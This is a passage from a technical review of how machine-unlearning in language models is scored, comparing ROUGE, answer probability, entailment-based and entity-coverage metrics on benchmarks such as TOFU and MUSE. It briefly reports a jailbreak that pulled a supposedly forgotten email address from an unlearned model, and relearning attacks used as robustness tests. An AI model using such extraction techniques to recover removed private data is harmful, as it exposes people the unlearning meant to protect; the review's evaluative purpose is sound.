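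DCUE scores were very low for all six unlearning methods tested. With 20 percent of the data to forget, the best method brought Llama-2-7B to 2.7 × 10^-42, compared with 3.9 × 10^-51 before unlearning and 1 for the retrained model. Miao and colleagues rank the methods by these scores, but differences between numbers this small probably mean little, and a simpler interpretation is that all six methods failed.

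Scoring only core tokens still doesn't account for the different ways the same fact can be worded. The evaluator feeds in the reference sentence up to the blank and checks the probability of one stored word. If a model switches from "surgeon" to "operates on patients", the core token's probability may drop even though the output still reveals the secret.

### Knowledge that greedy output hides

Despite these faults, probability metrics can reveal an answer that greedy decoding hides. If a wrong name has probability 0.36 and the right one 0.35, greedy decoding always gives the wrong name, but about a third of sampled answers would start with the right one. Maini and colleagues call this an illusion of forgetting and include answer probability in TOFU partly to detect it.

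*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduces UGBench, a benchmark that tests 13 unlearning methods on invented authors, Harry Potter and general facts. One method trains the model to refuse forget-set questions while continuing ordinary training on the retain set. The results below compare Llama-2-7B after this training with the retrained model on ten forgotten TOFU authors.

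| Model | ROUGE-L recall | Answer probability | Truth Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Retrained model | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

By ROUGE-L, the unlearned model has forgotten slightly more than a model that never learned the facts, but by answer probability it has forgotten far less. The training probably changed mainly how the answer begins. If the first of 20 tokens has probability 0.10 and the other 19 have 0.98 each, the answer probability is 0.87. The model would usually refuse, but it would probably complete the answer if given the opening words.

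Wang and colleagues also measured the probability of paraphrased answers directly. After unlearning two authors with six methods, their models gave reworded correct answers an average probability between 9.45 and 17.48 percent, and slightly more when the question was reworded too. They conclude that unlearned models can still recall paraphrased answers. That may well be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it because they did not report the same measurement for a retrained model. In the table above, a retrained model gives about 15 percent to the reference answers for authors it never saw. Some of that probability surely comes from the same grammar and names that produce ROUGE's floor. If the paraphrase figures are length-corrected, like the paper's other answer probabilities, they are also far higher than the chance of the model writing the whole sentence.

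### A test of the metrics themselves

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues tested 12 metrics on 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B that they had trained, 30 with the facts about 20 TOFU authors and 30 without. They varied the training texts so that a metric could not succeed just by detecting familiar wording. Some models learned the facts from the original answers, others from paraphrased answers or biographies. Of the models trained without the facts, some were trained only on the other authors, and others also on wrong answers or celebrity biographies. A metric's faithfulness is the chance that it ranks a random model trained on the facts above a random model trained without them, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

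The robustness tests used about 400 unlearned models from eight methods, counting only those that a metric classed as unlearned and that kept at least 80 percent of their utility. One test stored the model's weights at lower precision, which adds no knowledge and so should not raise the score. The other briefly trained the model on the forget set again. If its score rose faster than a retrained model's, some knowledge had probably survived unnoticed. The overall mark is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, and robustness is itself the harmonic mean of the two tests.

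| Metric | Faithfulness | Lower precision | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Extraction strength performed best overall. This agrees with an earlier, narrower test in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024), which compared scores before and after attacks on two models and four unlearning methods. The Truth Ratio did best on the specific question of whether a model has the knowledge.

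Scoring one paraphrase was less faithful than scoring the reference answer (0.71 against 0.82), so replacing one stored wording with another does not improve faithfulness. The Truth Ratio also uses a paraphrase but reached 0.95, probably because it divides by the probability of wrong answers in the same format, which largely cancels out the shared filler.

A metric can get a high mark in this test and still miss individual leaks. Each model's score is an average over 400 questions, which can separate models that have the knowledge from models that don't even if the metric scores many single answers wrongly. Extraction strength can therefore come first even though it handles trivial rewording poorly. The 60 models with known knowledge also hadn't been through unlearning, so the faithfulness test didn't include a model that unlearning had pushed from one wording to another. The robustness test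 did use unlearned models, but without an independent record of what knowledge each one retained.

The same paper also combines four of the metrics into a forgetting score that rewards low values without a floor. The retrained model scored 0.31, while gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, scored 0.97. Gradient difference ranked first of the eight methods on forgetting and utility, but last when the ranking also included privacy tests, which measure how closely a model resembles the retrained one.

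None of the 12 metrics measures whether an answer means the same as the reference. An NLI classifier or an LLM judge could go through the same test, but Dorna and colleagues did not include either.

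## The Entailment Score of Yuan and colleagues

NLI came into common use in unlearning through the Entailment Score, which Yuan and colleagues presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. An NLI classifier labels each pair of output and reference answer, and the score is the share of pairs labelled entailment:

Entailment Score = (number of pairs labelled entailment) / (number of pairs)

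It should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

The idea of using entailment to judge answers predates the Entailment Score. Yuan and colleagues follow *Learning to Refuse* (2024), in which Liu, Zhu and colleagues worked on protecting real people whom a model has memorised, and also cite a 2008 system that used entailment to validate answers. Their classifier is a DeBERTa language model that Damien Sileo trained on a large collection of language tasks and released in 2023. They used it as released and do not report checking its labels against human readers.

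### Which text is the premise

Yuan and colleagues give the direction of entailment only in an appendix, and it differs between the sets of questions.

| Questions | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, forget set | output | reference |
| TOFU, retain set | reference | output |
| Real people, both sets | output | reference |

On TOFU's forget set, the Entailment Score tests whether a reader could infer the reference from the output. On the retain set, everything in the output has to follow from the reference, so an invented detail counts against the model. The retain-set test doesn't suit the references for real people, which are so short ("Dario Argento is Italian") that almost any fuller answer would fail.

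The forget-set test checks whether the output entails the whole reference, so a partial leak, such as two of an author's four book titles, counts as forgotten. Yuan and colleagues describe a less strict test, which checks whether any information in the reference can be inferred from the output.

The classifier can also miss very short leaks, such as a bare "Nikolai Abilov", because it is not given the question. Yuan and colleagues label a pair "not entailment" whenever its ROUGE is below 0.1, because the classifier had trouble with the strings of meaningless characters that some unlearned models produce. This rule would exclude "Nikolai Abilov", which has a recall of 0.09, regardless of the classifier's output. The Entailment Score therefore depends partly on word overlap, and the rule discards some of the leaks that word overlap scores least accurately.

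### A wrong name in the right sentence

The metric works as intended on the example Yuan and colleagues chose. A TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on 08/09/1956. The reference answer repeats these details and gives the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model that had unlearned two authors replied that the author's name is Fatima Al-Sabah and that she was born in Kuwait City on that date.

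Nine of the reference's 23 words appear in the same order in this reply, for a ROUGE-L recall of 0.39, but none of them is part of the name. The bare answer "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" would reveal the secret but score only 4/23, or 0.17. The classifier labels the Fatima reply a contradiction, so it does not count as a leak.

### Where the two scores diverge

Yuan and colleagues report both scores for every method they tested. The table shows some forget-set results for gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO). Each method also needs a way to protect the retain set, either ordinary training on it or a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on it close to the original model's.

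| Forget set | Method | ROUGE-L recall | Entailment Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TOFU authors | GA + retain training | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 2 TOFU authors | GA + KL | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 20 TOFU authors | NPO + retain training | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 20 TOFU authors | NPO + KL | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 20 real people | none (original model) | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 20 real people | NPO + retain training | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The gap is widest for the real people. After NPO, the outputs still contain about half of the reference words, but only 29 of 400 entail the reference. Yuan and colleagues conclude that NPO tends to produce relevant but incorrect answers. An evaluator using only ROUGE would have thought that much of the knowledge remained.

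The original model's score of 0.69 is lower than one might expect, given that the model was known to have memorised these people well. The missing 31 percent is probably due partly to the model's mistakes and partly to the classifier's, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

With 20 authors to forget, the two versions of NPO have almost the same ROUGE, but the classifier found 29 leaks in 300 sampled answers for one and 45 for the other. With two authors, ROUGE and the Entailment Score rank the versions of gradient ascent in opposite orders, but the difference of 12 leaks against 9 on only 40 questions is too small to say which version is better.

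The small forget set also matters for a finding about Forget Quality, the p-value from a test comparing an unlearned model's Truth Ratios with a retrained model's. After nine passes over the forget set, NPO reached a Forget Quality of 0.92, which looks like nearly perfect forgetting, but its Entailment Score was 0.275, or 11 answers out of 40. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence of insufficient unlearning, and they may be right, but they give no Entailment Score for the retrained model, whose guesses might also entail a few of the vaguer references. The count also moved between 8 and 12 over the last seven passes, so small changes mean little.

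The score can be badly misleading on the retain set. The results below are for NPO with the KL penalty as the number of forgotten authors grows. Token entropy measures how varied the words of an output are, from 0 if one word is repeated throughout to 1 if every word is different.

| Authors to forget | ROUGE-L recall | Token entropy | Entailment Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
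| 10 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

As the model loses more of its wording and becomes repetitive, its Entailment Score more than doubles. A likely cause is that the test uses the reference as the premise, so an output with very little information passes easily. For example, "She is an author" follows from almost any TOFU reference. The classifier may also mislabel repetitive text. In either case, a high Entailment Score on the retain set does not show that the model can still answer the questions correctly.

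### Similarity of sentence embeddings

Yuan and colleagues add another semantic measure, the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. Sentence-BERT, a neural network, turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector), and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. For vectors u and v,

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 if they point the same way. Negative values are set to 0. The two texts are the model's outputs before and after unlearning, not the output and the reference. On TOFU this makes little difference on the forget set, because the original model recites the references almost exactly.

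Cosine similarity was meant partly for cases like the Grimkov answer, where a model adds a list of invented titles to a short reply. It is much less useful for finding leaks, because it separates refusals from answers on the right topic much better than it separates right answers from wrong ones. For gradient ascent with the KL penalty on two authors, the average similarity was 0.78, although the classifier found only nine leaks in 40 answers. Even if all nine had a similarity of 1, the other 31 must have averaged 0.72. Two models trained directly on replies such as "I don't know" averaged 0.03 and 0.05 on the same questions.

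The Fatima reply shows why. An embedding summarises a whole sentence, and most of this one, like the reference, concerns an author's name, Kuwait City and a date of birth. The name is the only part that matters for forgetting, but it is a small part of the text and so has little influence on the vector.

In *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) nevertheless use embeddings for their main leak metric. They compare each output with the target text and count a leak if the cosine similarity is at least 0.85. They test each fact with several prompts, including paraphrases, fill-in-the-blank questions and aliases, and report "soft leakage", the average share of prompts that produce a leak. Their method, GraphSU, extends unlearning from the requested examples to related ones. On TOFU, with whole answers as the target, it lowered soft leakage by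 46 percentage points compared with unlearning only the requested examples, but 47 percent remained.

A high cut-off like 0.85 will exclude many answers that are merely on topic, but it can still admit a long sentence with one wrong name or exclude a short answer that contains only the secret. The outputs must have changed a great deal to produce a drop of 46 points, but the remaining 47 percent is hard to interpret as the share of facts that a person could still learn.

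### Forget Efficacy

Yuan and colleagues combine five forget-set measures into one number, Forget Efficacy:

Forget Efficacy = 1 − (R + P + T + C + E) / 5

R is ROUGE-L recall, P is answer probability, C is cosine similarity and E is the Entailment Score. T is 1 − min(TR, 1/TR), where TR is the Truth Ratio, so T is 0 when the model assigns equal probability to right and wrong answers. Higher Forget Efficacy is supposed to mean better forgetting.

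The Entailment Score is the only one of the five metrics that tests whether the output states the fact, and it has a weight of one fifth. The first two rows below are real results for two forgotten authors. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains the model to prefer refusals to the true answers. The last row is an invented example of a model that reveals every fact in new words.

| Model | R | P | T | C | E | Forget Efficacy |
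|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA + retain training | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| DPO + retain training | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Leaks everything, reworded | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The model that leaks every fact scores higher than DPO, which leaked on 5 questions out of 40. Gradient ascent also scores higher than DPO, despite 12 leaks. The main reason is DPO's high answer probability. This matters because it suggests that someone could still extract the answers by other means, but it is a separate problem from leaks in the model's responses to users. An average of the two measures doesn't show which problem a method has addressed.

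ROUGE and cosine similarity both measure closeness to the old wording, so together they have twice the weight of the Entailment Score. They also penalise harmless guesses. The retrained model's ROUGE of 0.4082 would by itself lower its score by 0.08. By contrast, the original model in the real-people test still scored 0.30 even though it had unlearned nothing.

Later papers have kept the name Forget Efficacy but changed the formula. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, by Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), trains the model to imitate a copy of itself whose attention is spread more evenly over the preceding words, which makes facts harder to recall. It evaluates the result with the same six metrics, but its Forget Efficacy is a harmonic mean that leaves out cosine similarity and includes token entropy. This table compares the two versions of Forget Efficacy when the model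 is made to forget 20 authors. Maximum entropy, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability.

| Method (each with retain training) | Yuan and colleagues | Zare Zade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.93 | 0.0001 |
| NPO | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The runs were separate, so the models differ somewhat, but most of the reversal probably comes from token entropy. Gradient ascent and maximum entropy can leave a model that repeats one word or symbol. Such a model scores well under the older formula but poorly under the newer one, because its token entropy is close to zero and a harmonic mean is close to zero if any of its terms is.

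The harmonic mean also fixes the invented case above, because a model with an Entailment Score of 1 now gets zero, but it penalizes partial failure much less. If the other four terms are 0.75, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.95, a model that leaks half the facts gets 0.73, compared with 0.85 for one that leaks none. Zare Zade and colleagues also report 0.73 for NPO, and a reader who sees only Forget Efficacy can't tell whether a method with this score leaks rarely or on half the questions.

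### Scoring a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an evaluator has two texts to check. In R-TOFU, Yoon and colleagues apply the Entailment Score to the final answers, using each answer as the premise, but they don't apply it to the reasoning or say why. One difficulty is that the reasoning is full of guesses and corrections ("Wait, I think..."), so it may mention a fact without clearly asserting it.

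They use ROUGE and cosine similarity instead, after matching the steps. If the reference reasoning has K steps r_1, …, r_K and the model writes steps g_1, g_2 and so on, then

step-wise score = (1/K) × sum over k of [max over j of sim(r_k, g_j)]

where sim is either ROUGE-L recall or cosine similarity. Each reference step is compared with the most similar step in the output, wherever that occurs. In an example where the model kept its reasoning but changed the order, full-text ROUGE was 0.38 and step-wise ROUGE was 0.52. Matching by steps also helps with the opposite error. In another example, the output began with exactly the same sentence as the reference and then left out the key content. This one sentence inflated the full-text cosine similarity, whereas the step-wise version counts it as only one step among several.

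The matching corrects for order, but a step that rewords the secret still gets a low ROUGE score, and a step that resembles the original except for a wrong name still gets a high cosine similarity. Yoon and colleagues therefore also ask GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 1, how much the reasoning retains or hints at the forgotten answer.

In one experiment, they trained the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about two authors but left its reasoning out of the training. They took one harmonic mean of the scores for the final answers and another for the reasoning, where 1 means complete forgetting. The final answers got 0.92 and the reasoning got 0.08. A user who could read the reasoning would still find most of the facts there, and no scorer could have detected this from the final answers.

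### Facts that the model is allowed to keep

An entailment classifier can also correctly label an answer as entailment when the answer is not a failure of unlearning. In MUSE, a model must forget some news articles and keep others, and the two groups share many facts. If a forgotten article and a retained one both give the year the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland, the model should still be able to give it.

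Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, built a tool called LUCID to remove such questions. It extracts facts from both groups of articles in the form (entity, relation, entity), deletes every fact that occurs in both, and has a language model write questions about the rest. This removed 32 percent of the facts in the news articles to be forgotten and left 69,609 of 126,224 questions. In a manual check of 100 news passages, only 76 percent of the extracted facts were accurate.

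The removal changed the scores by different amounts. The figures below are for the task-vector method, which trains the model further on the unwanted text and then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original weights. The percentages in the last row are calculated from the published counts.

| Measure | All questions | Shared facts removed | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ROUGE | 0.28 | 0.22 | 21% |
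| Entailment Score | 0.46 | 0.34 | 26% |
| Answers with a ROUGE recall of 1 | 14% | 7% | 52% |

Jiang and colleagues found that shared facts inflated ROUGE by 20 to 26 percent and the Entailment Score by 32 to 35 percent across four methods. Higher scores on forget-set questions suggest that more knowledge is left, so this inflation makes unlearning look less effective than it is, although Jiang and colleagues write that it may make unlearning look more effective.

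After the removal, the news model's Entailment Score was 0.34 before unlearning and still 0.31 after the best of the four methods. The methods may have barely worked, or the classifier may accept many answers regardless of what the model has learned. A retrained model's score would help decide between these explanations, but Jiang and colleagues do not report one.

Their counts give some reason to suspect the classifier. On the LUCID questions about news, it found five times as many leaks in the original model as the strict ROUGE test did (23,605 against 4,688). On MUSE's 100 news questions, it found fewer than ROUGE did (19 against 33). The strangest result came from one version of NPO on MUSE's questions about the Harry Potter books, where the number of answers with a ROUGE recall of 1 fell from 25 to 0 but the number labelled entailment rose from 15 to 34. NPO cannot have taught the model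 new facts about Harry Potter, so the classifier must have missed leaks before unlearning or wrongly labelled answers as entailment after it.

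## ReLearn's forgetting rate and the matching of names

On the forget set, the Entailment Score depends on a single NLI label for each answer. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combine the same classifier with a check for the reference answer's key terms. They built this metric to test their unlearning method, also called ReLearn, which trains the model to give vague but relevant answers to forget-set questions. For example, if asked how fans can contact an author, the model should mention "conventional electronic communication channels" and not her email address. Unlike ROUGE-L, the metric is meant to focus on key information such as the address.

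### The two formulas

The check for key terms is called entity coverage:

E = (number of the reference's entities that also occur in the output) / (number of entities in the reference)

Xu and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, to list the entities. They prompt it to include names, email addresses, places, dates, organisations, events, technical terms and the main nouns of longer phrases, and to leave out anything already in the question. The same entity can appear in slightly different forms, so they compare entities by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

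The Knowledge Forgetting Rate (KFR) is the share of forget-set questions for which

E < 0.3 or NLI(output, reference) = contradiction

The Knowledge Retention Rate (KRR) is the share of retain-set questions for which

E > 0.3 and NLI(reference, output) ≠ contradiction

The first text in each pair of brackets is the premise. Higher is better for both rates. The appendix describes the NLI part as the share of pairs labelled entailment, but neither formula uses that label.

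Xu and colleagues set both thresholds low, at 0.3, and explain why. In KFR, either condition is enough, so low coverage can establish forgetting even if the classifier finds no contradiction. In KRR, both conditions must hold, so coverage only ensures that some of the entities remain, and the test relies mainly on the classifier.

### Contradiction instead of missing entailment

The Entailment Score counts an answer as forgotten if its label is neutral or contradiction. In KFR, only contradiction is enough on its own, and the result for a neutral or entailment label depends on coverage. KFR needs coverage because an answer like "I'm not certain about that" contradicts nothing and would otherwise count as a leak.

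The table below shows both rules applied to the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, with the reference shortened to "Her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed". The two entities, "engineer" and "unemployed", are an assumption about what DeepSeek-V3 would list. The labels are those a careful reader would give.

| Output | Leak? | Coverage | NLI label | Entailment Score | KFR |
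|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'm not certain about that | no | 0/2 | neutral | forgotten | forgotten |
| Her father is a makeup artist and her mother is a scientist | no | 0/2 | contradiction | forgotten | forgotten |
| Her parents came from very different backgrounds | no | 0/2 | neutral | forgotten | forgotten |
| Her dad designs bridges and her mum doesn't work | yes | 0/2 | entailment | leak | forgotten |

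Both rules get the three harmless answers right. KFR misses the paraphrased leak, even though the classifier labelled it correctly, because low coverage alone is enough for KFR to count an answer as forgotten. The embeddings might match "doesn't work" with "unemployed", but only if DeepSeek-V3 had listed "doesn't work" as an entity. That match would raise coverage to 1/2, and KFR would then detect the leak.

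The contradiction label helps when an answer names the right entities but gets the relation between them wrong. "Her mother is a civil engineer and her father is unemployed" has full coverage, and KFR would count it as a leak if the classifier didn't label it a contradiction.

On the retain set, checking for contradictions is more lenient than requiring entailment, and sometimes more sensible. One question asks which other awards the fictional author Marco Rossi has been nominated for. After ReLearn, the model still named the right prize but made up a new reason for the nomination. Yuan and colleagues' retain-set test would fail this answer because the made-up reason doesn't follow from the reference. KRR accepts it unless the classifier detects a contradiction, because it contains half of the entities in the original model's answer. Accepting it is more sensible here because the question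 asked only about the awards.

### Results beside ROUGE

Xu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on 200 forget-set and 200 retain-set questions from TOFU, with 20 authors to forget. These are some of their results:

| Method | Forget ROUGE-L | KFR | Retain ROUGE-L | KRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
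| NPO + retain training | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| NPO + KL | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| ReLearn | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

NPO with the KL penalty forgot slightly more than ReLearn as measured by ROUGE, but less as measured by KFR. It left about 64 of 200 answers not forgotten, compared with 38 for ReLearn. The same reversal occurs on KnowUnDo, a set of GPT-4-written questions about sensitive personal details. NPO has a lower ROUGE there than ReLearn (0.24 against 0.30), which indicates more forgetting, but also a lower KFR (0.82 against 0.88), which indicates less.

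Gradient ascent's perfect KFR, like its ROUGE score of zero, reflects a collapsed model. The model answered one TOFU question with a string of dollar signs and question marks, which contains no entities and so has zero coverage. Xu and colleagues therefore also report fluency, which GPT-4o rated 1.03 out of 5 for gradient ascent's forget-set answers and 4.76 for ReLearn's.

The best evidence for KFR comes from *Decouple to Forget*, whose method, D2F, tries to remove only the sensitive facts from an answer and keep the rest of the sentence. Its answers should therefore have high ROUGE scores even when the method works. Three volunteers rated forgetting under five methods from 1 to 3 on a random sample of 100 TOFU questions.

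| Method | Forget ROUGE-L | KFR | Volunteers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.05 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.95 | 2.86 |
| ReLearn | 0.27 | 0.92 | 2.67 |
| D2F | 0.52 | 0.89 | 2.56 |
| DPO | 0.25 | 0.85 | 2.10 |

KFR ranks the methods in the same order as the volunteers did. ROUGE ranks DPO third, although the volunteers rated it worst, and makes D2F appear to leak much more than the other methods. The comparison covers only five methods, and as in the *OpenUnlearning* test, good averages can hide errors on single answers. The same caution applies to a second check, in which a small language model judged that D2F had forgotten 88 percent of the answers, compared with 89 percent according to KFR.

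KFR figures from different papers are also hard to compare. ReLearn's KFR on TOFU is 0.92 here and 0.81 in the original paper, and its KRR is 0.82 here and 0.98 there.

### Partial leaks

The Entailment Score misses an answer that reveals only one of two facts, because it tests the reference as a whole. KFR can catch such an answer if the one fact lifts coverage above 0.3, which depends on how many other entities the reference contains.

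Xu and colleagues tested a model treated with NPO using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training. The model gave the full email address of an invented author, Priya Gupta. The original model's answer has three entities (the email address, a street address and a city), so if that answer is the reference, coverage is 1/3, just high enough for KFR to register the leak. If the answer had also included a phone number, coverage would have been 1/4, and KFR would have counted the correct email address as forgotten.

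Ordinary nouns can lower coverage in the same way. The original model's answer about the fiction of Elvin Mammadov, another invented author, has eight entities, including "norms", "experiences" and "emotions". *Decouple to Forget* treats the LGBTQ+ themes and the Azerbaijani culture as the sensitive part. The answer "His characters are LGBTQ and Azerbaijani" would reveal both, but its coverage would be 2/8.

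A partial leak can also go undetected because the rest of the answer is wrong. Asked about the parents of Sanna Kaarina Laaksonen, an NPO model correctly said that one was a financial advisor but said the other was an interior designer instead of an investigative journalist. This question was from the retain set, but if it had been in the forget set, the wrong job would make the answer a contradiction, and KFR would count it as forgotten even though it reveals the other parent's job. The Entailment Score would also miss the leak.

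The remedy is to split the reference into single claims c_1, …, c_K and check each of them separately:

leaked share = (number of claims for which NLI(output, c_k) = entailment) / K

For Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, the two claims are "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer" and "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's mother is unemployed".

| Output | Whole reference | Father's job | Mother's job | Leaked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
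| Her father is a civil engineer | neutral | entailment | neutral | 1/2 |
| Her father is a civil engineer and her mother is a scientist | contradiction | entailment | contradiction | 1/2 |
| Her dad designs bridges and her mum doesn't work | entailment | entailment | entailment | 2/2 |

Splitting the reference into claims also lets the evaluator leave out those that nobody needs to protect. For example, TOFU's full reference calls the parents "distinguished". An output that gives both parents' jobs doesn't entail this, so a strict classifier could label even a complete leak neutral.

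Checking an answer against more claims raises the chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly finds entailment in 5 percent of cases, and its errors are independent, a harmless answer checked against five claims has a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95^5) of at least one false alarm. Splitting the text into claims can also introduce errors, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' extracted facts.

*Decouple to Forget* splits answers in this way, but for training. It breaks each answer into atomic facts, looks for the smallest set whose removal stops the disclosure, and trains the model on a version without them. For example, it replaces "civil engineer" with a vaguer phrase about a technical field. For scoring, it still uses KFR, even in a test on 80 dialogues built from examples with at least two sensitive facts each. KFR was 0.95 on the dialogues and 0.96 on single-turn questions. However, a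 model could have revealed one fact in four without lowering KFR.

Another option is a graded score. *CiPO* (2026) rates reasoning from 0 to 1, much as Yoon and colleagues did. Xu and colleagues gave their human raters a five-point scale, with a level for answers that contain "some elements" of the sensitive knowledge. A grade can register a partial leak but doesn't show what leaked, since a 0.5 could mean that the model gave the father's job in full or that it hinted at both jobs.

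### Counting only what the question left out

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, replace ROUGE-L with a simpler metric, novel-entity recall. It needs neither a classifier nor a language model. Despite the name, its "entities" are all words of at least three letters that aren't on a list of common function words, plus all numbers. With N for the reference's entities that do not occur in the question,

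novel-entity recall = (number of entities in N that occur in the output) / (number of entities in N)

If N is empty, the recall is 0. The forget score is 1 minus the average recall on the forget set.

The example is TOFU's question about the genre in which Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes. The reference is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". The question already contains the name, "predominantly" and "genre", so N consists of "historical", "fiction" and "writes" (the question has "write", which an exact matcher treats as a different word). The outputs below are made up.

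| Output | Leak? | ROUGE-L recall | Novel-entity recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance | no | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Historical fiction | yes | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Novels set in past centuries | yes | 0.10 | 0.00 |

This improves on ROUGE for the first two answers, because a short leak now scores higher than a wrong answer that copies the old sentence. It still misses the third answer because it counts only exact words.

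Filler that isn't in the question remains a problem. With a typical list of function words removed, the reference about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents has seven new words: distinguished, father, working, civil, engineer, mother and unemployed. The wrong answer that reuses the whole sentence matches four of them, for a recall of 0.57. The correct paraphrase, "Dad was a civil engineer, mum had no job", matches two, for 0.29. The gap is smaller than with ROUGE (0.86 against 0.14), but the wrong answer still scores higher.

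The metric is especially likely to misjudge facts without a name or number. If a question about a woman's family has the reference "She has no children", the metric drops "no" because it has only two letters, which leaves "children". The false answer "She has three children" then gets a recall of 1, and the correct "She is childless" gets 0. If the question is "Is she a surgeon or a teacher?", the reference "She is a surgeon" has no word that isn't already in the question, so every output counts as forgotten.

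Exact matching is a particular concern for Tiwary and colleagues' method. The original model, which still has all the facts, drafts each answer. If it assigns the draft a much higher probability than an unlearned model does, the system rejects the draft and has the original model try again, up to three times, with the content words of the rejected drafts blocked. Adding this system to eleven unlearning methods, with ten TOFU authors to forget, raised Llama-3.1-8B's average forget score from 0.75 to 0.93. But the blocked words are the kind that novel-entity recall counts. A model that still has the facts may well express the answer in other words when the usual ones are blocked. The system would reject some of those drafts too, but the forget score can't measure how many are accepted.

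## How far NLI models recognise sameness of meaning

The Entailment Score and KFR both depend on an NLI classifier. Most of the evidence on how well these classifiers judge meaning comes from outside unlearning, where researchers have used them to check restaurant descriptions, translations and answers to trivia questions.

### Checking a text against a list of facts

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, tested systems that turn data into prose. Such a system receives a list of facts, for example that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area, and should write a text that states all of them and adds nothing. Dušek and Kasner turn each fact into a short sentence and check entailment in both directions:

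- To find omissions, they use the whole text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. A fact that the text doesn't entail counts as omitted.
- To find inventions, they use all the facts together as the premise and the text as the hypothesis. If the facts don't entail the text, it contains something made up.

The omission check works like the claim-by-claim leak test for Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, except that in unlearning a missing fact is the goal. The classifier was a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs from several genres.

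In their main example, the text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The classifier assigns entailment a probability of 0.97 for the claim that Blue Spice is in the riverside area and only 0.04 for the claim that it is a pub, so the check correctly finds one omission. But it assigns contradiction a probability of 0.87 for the pub claim, where a careful reader would choose neutral, since some pubs admit children. This error doesn't affect the Entailment Score, but under KFR's contradiction rule, an answer that revealed one fact and merely left out another could count as forgotten even with high entity coverage.

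Dušek and Kasner compared the final verdict, correct or not, with several standards.

| Texts | Standard | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, a dataset with varied wording | crowdworkers' ratings | over 75% |
| E2E restaurant descriptions by competing systems | a handcrafted script | 93% |
| E2E restaurant descriptions by one system | experts | 98% |
| E2E restaurant descriptions by people | experts | 70% |

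The 98 percent agreement with the experts is high partly because few of the system's texts contained an error. The published precision and recall imply that only about 9 percent did, so a rule that passed every text would have agreed with the experts 91 percent of the time. About 40 percent of the human-written texts contained an error, so the same rule would have agreed 60 percent of the time there. The classifier made about three quarters fewer mistakes than this rule on the system's texts, but only a quarter fewer on the human-written ones.

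Dušek and Kasner attribute the weaker result to the greater variety of human writing. This is a concern for unlearning, because a model that has lost the stored phrasing but kept the fact may also express that fact in varied ways.

Some of the disagreement between the classifier and the crowdworkers came from errors in the human ratings. When Dušek and Kasner reread 100 WebNLG texts on which the two disagreed, they sided with the classifier on 42. The crowdworkers had often marked down accurate texts for clumsy writing. The classifier's confidence had a correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings, compared with 0.59 for BLEU and 0.73 for METEOR, two older metrics based mainly on word overlap. Its clearer advantage was that it didn't need a human-written reference text.

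### Wrong facts in familiar sentences

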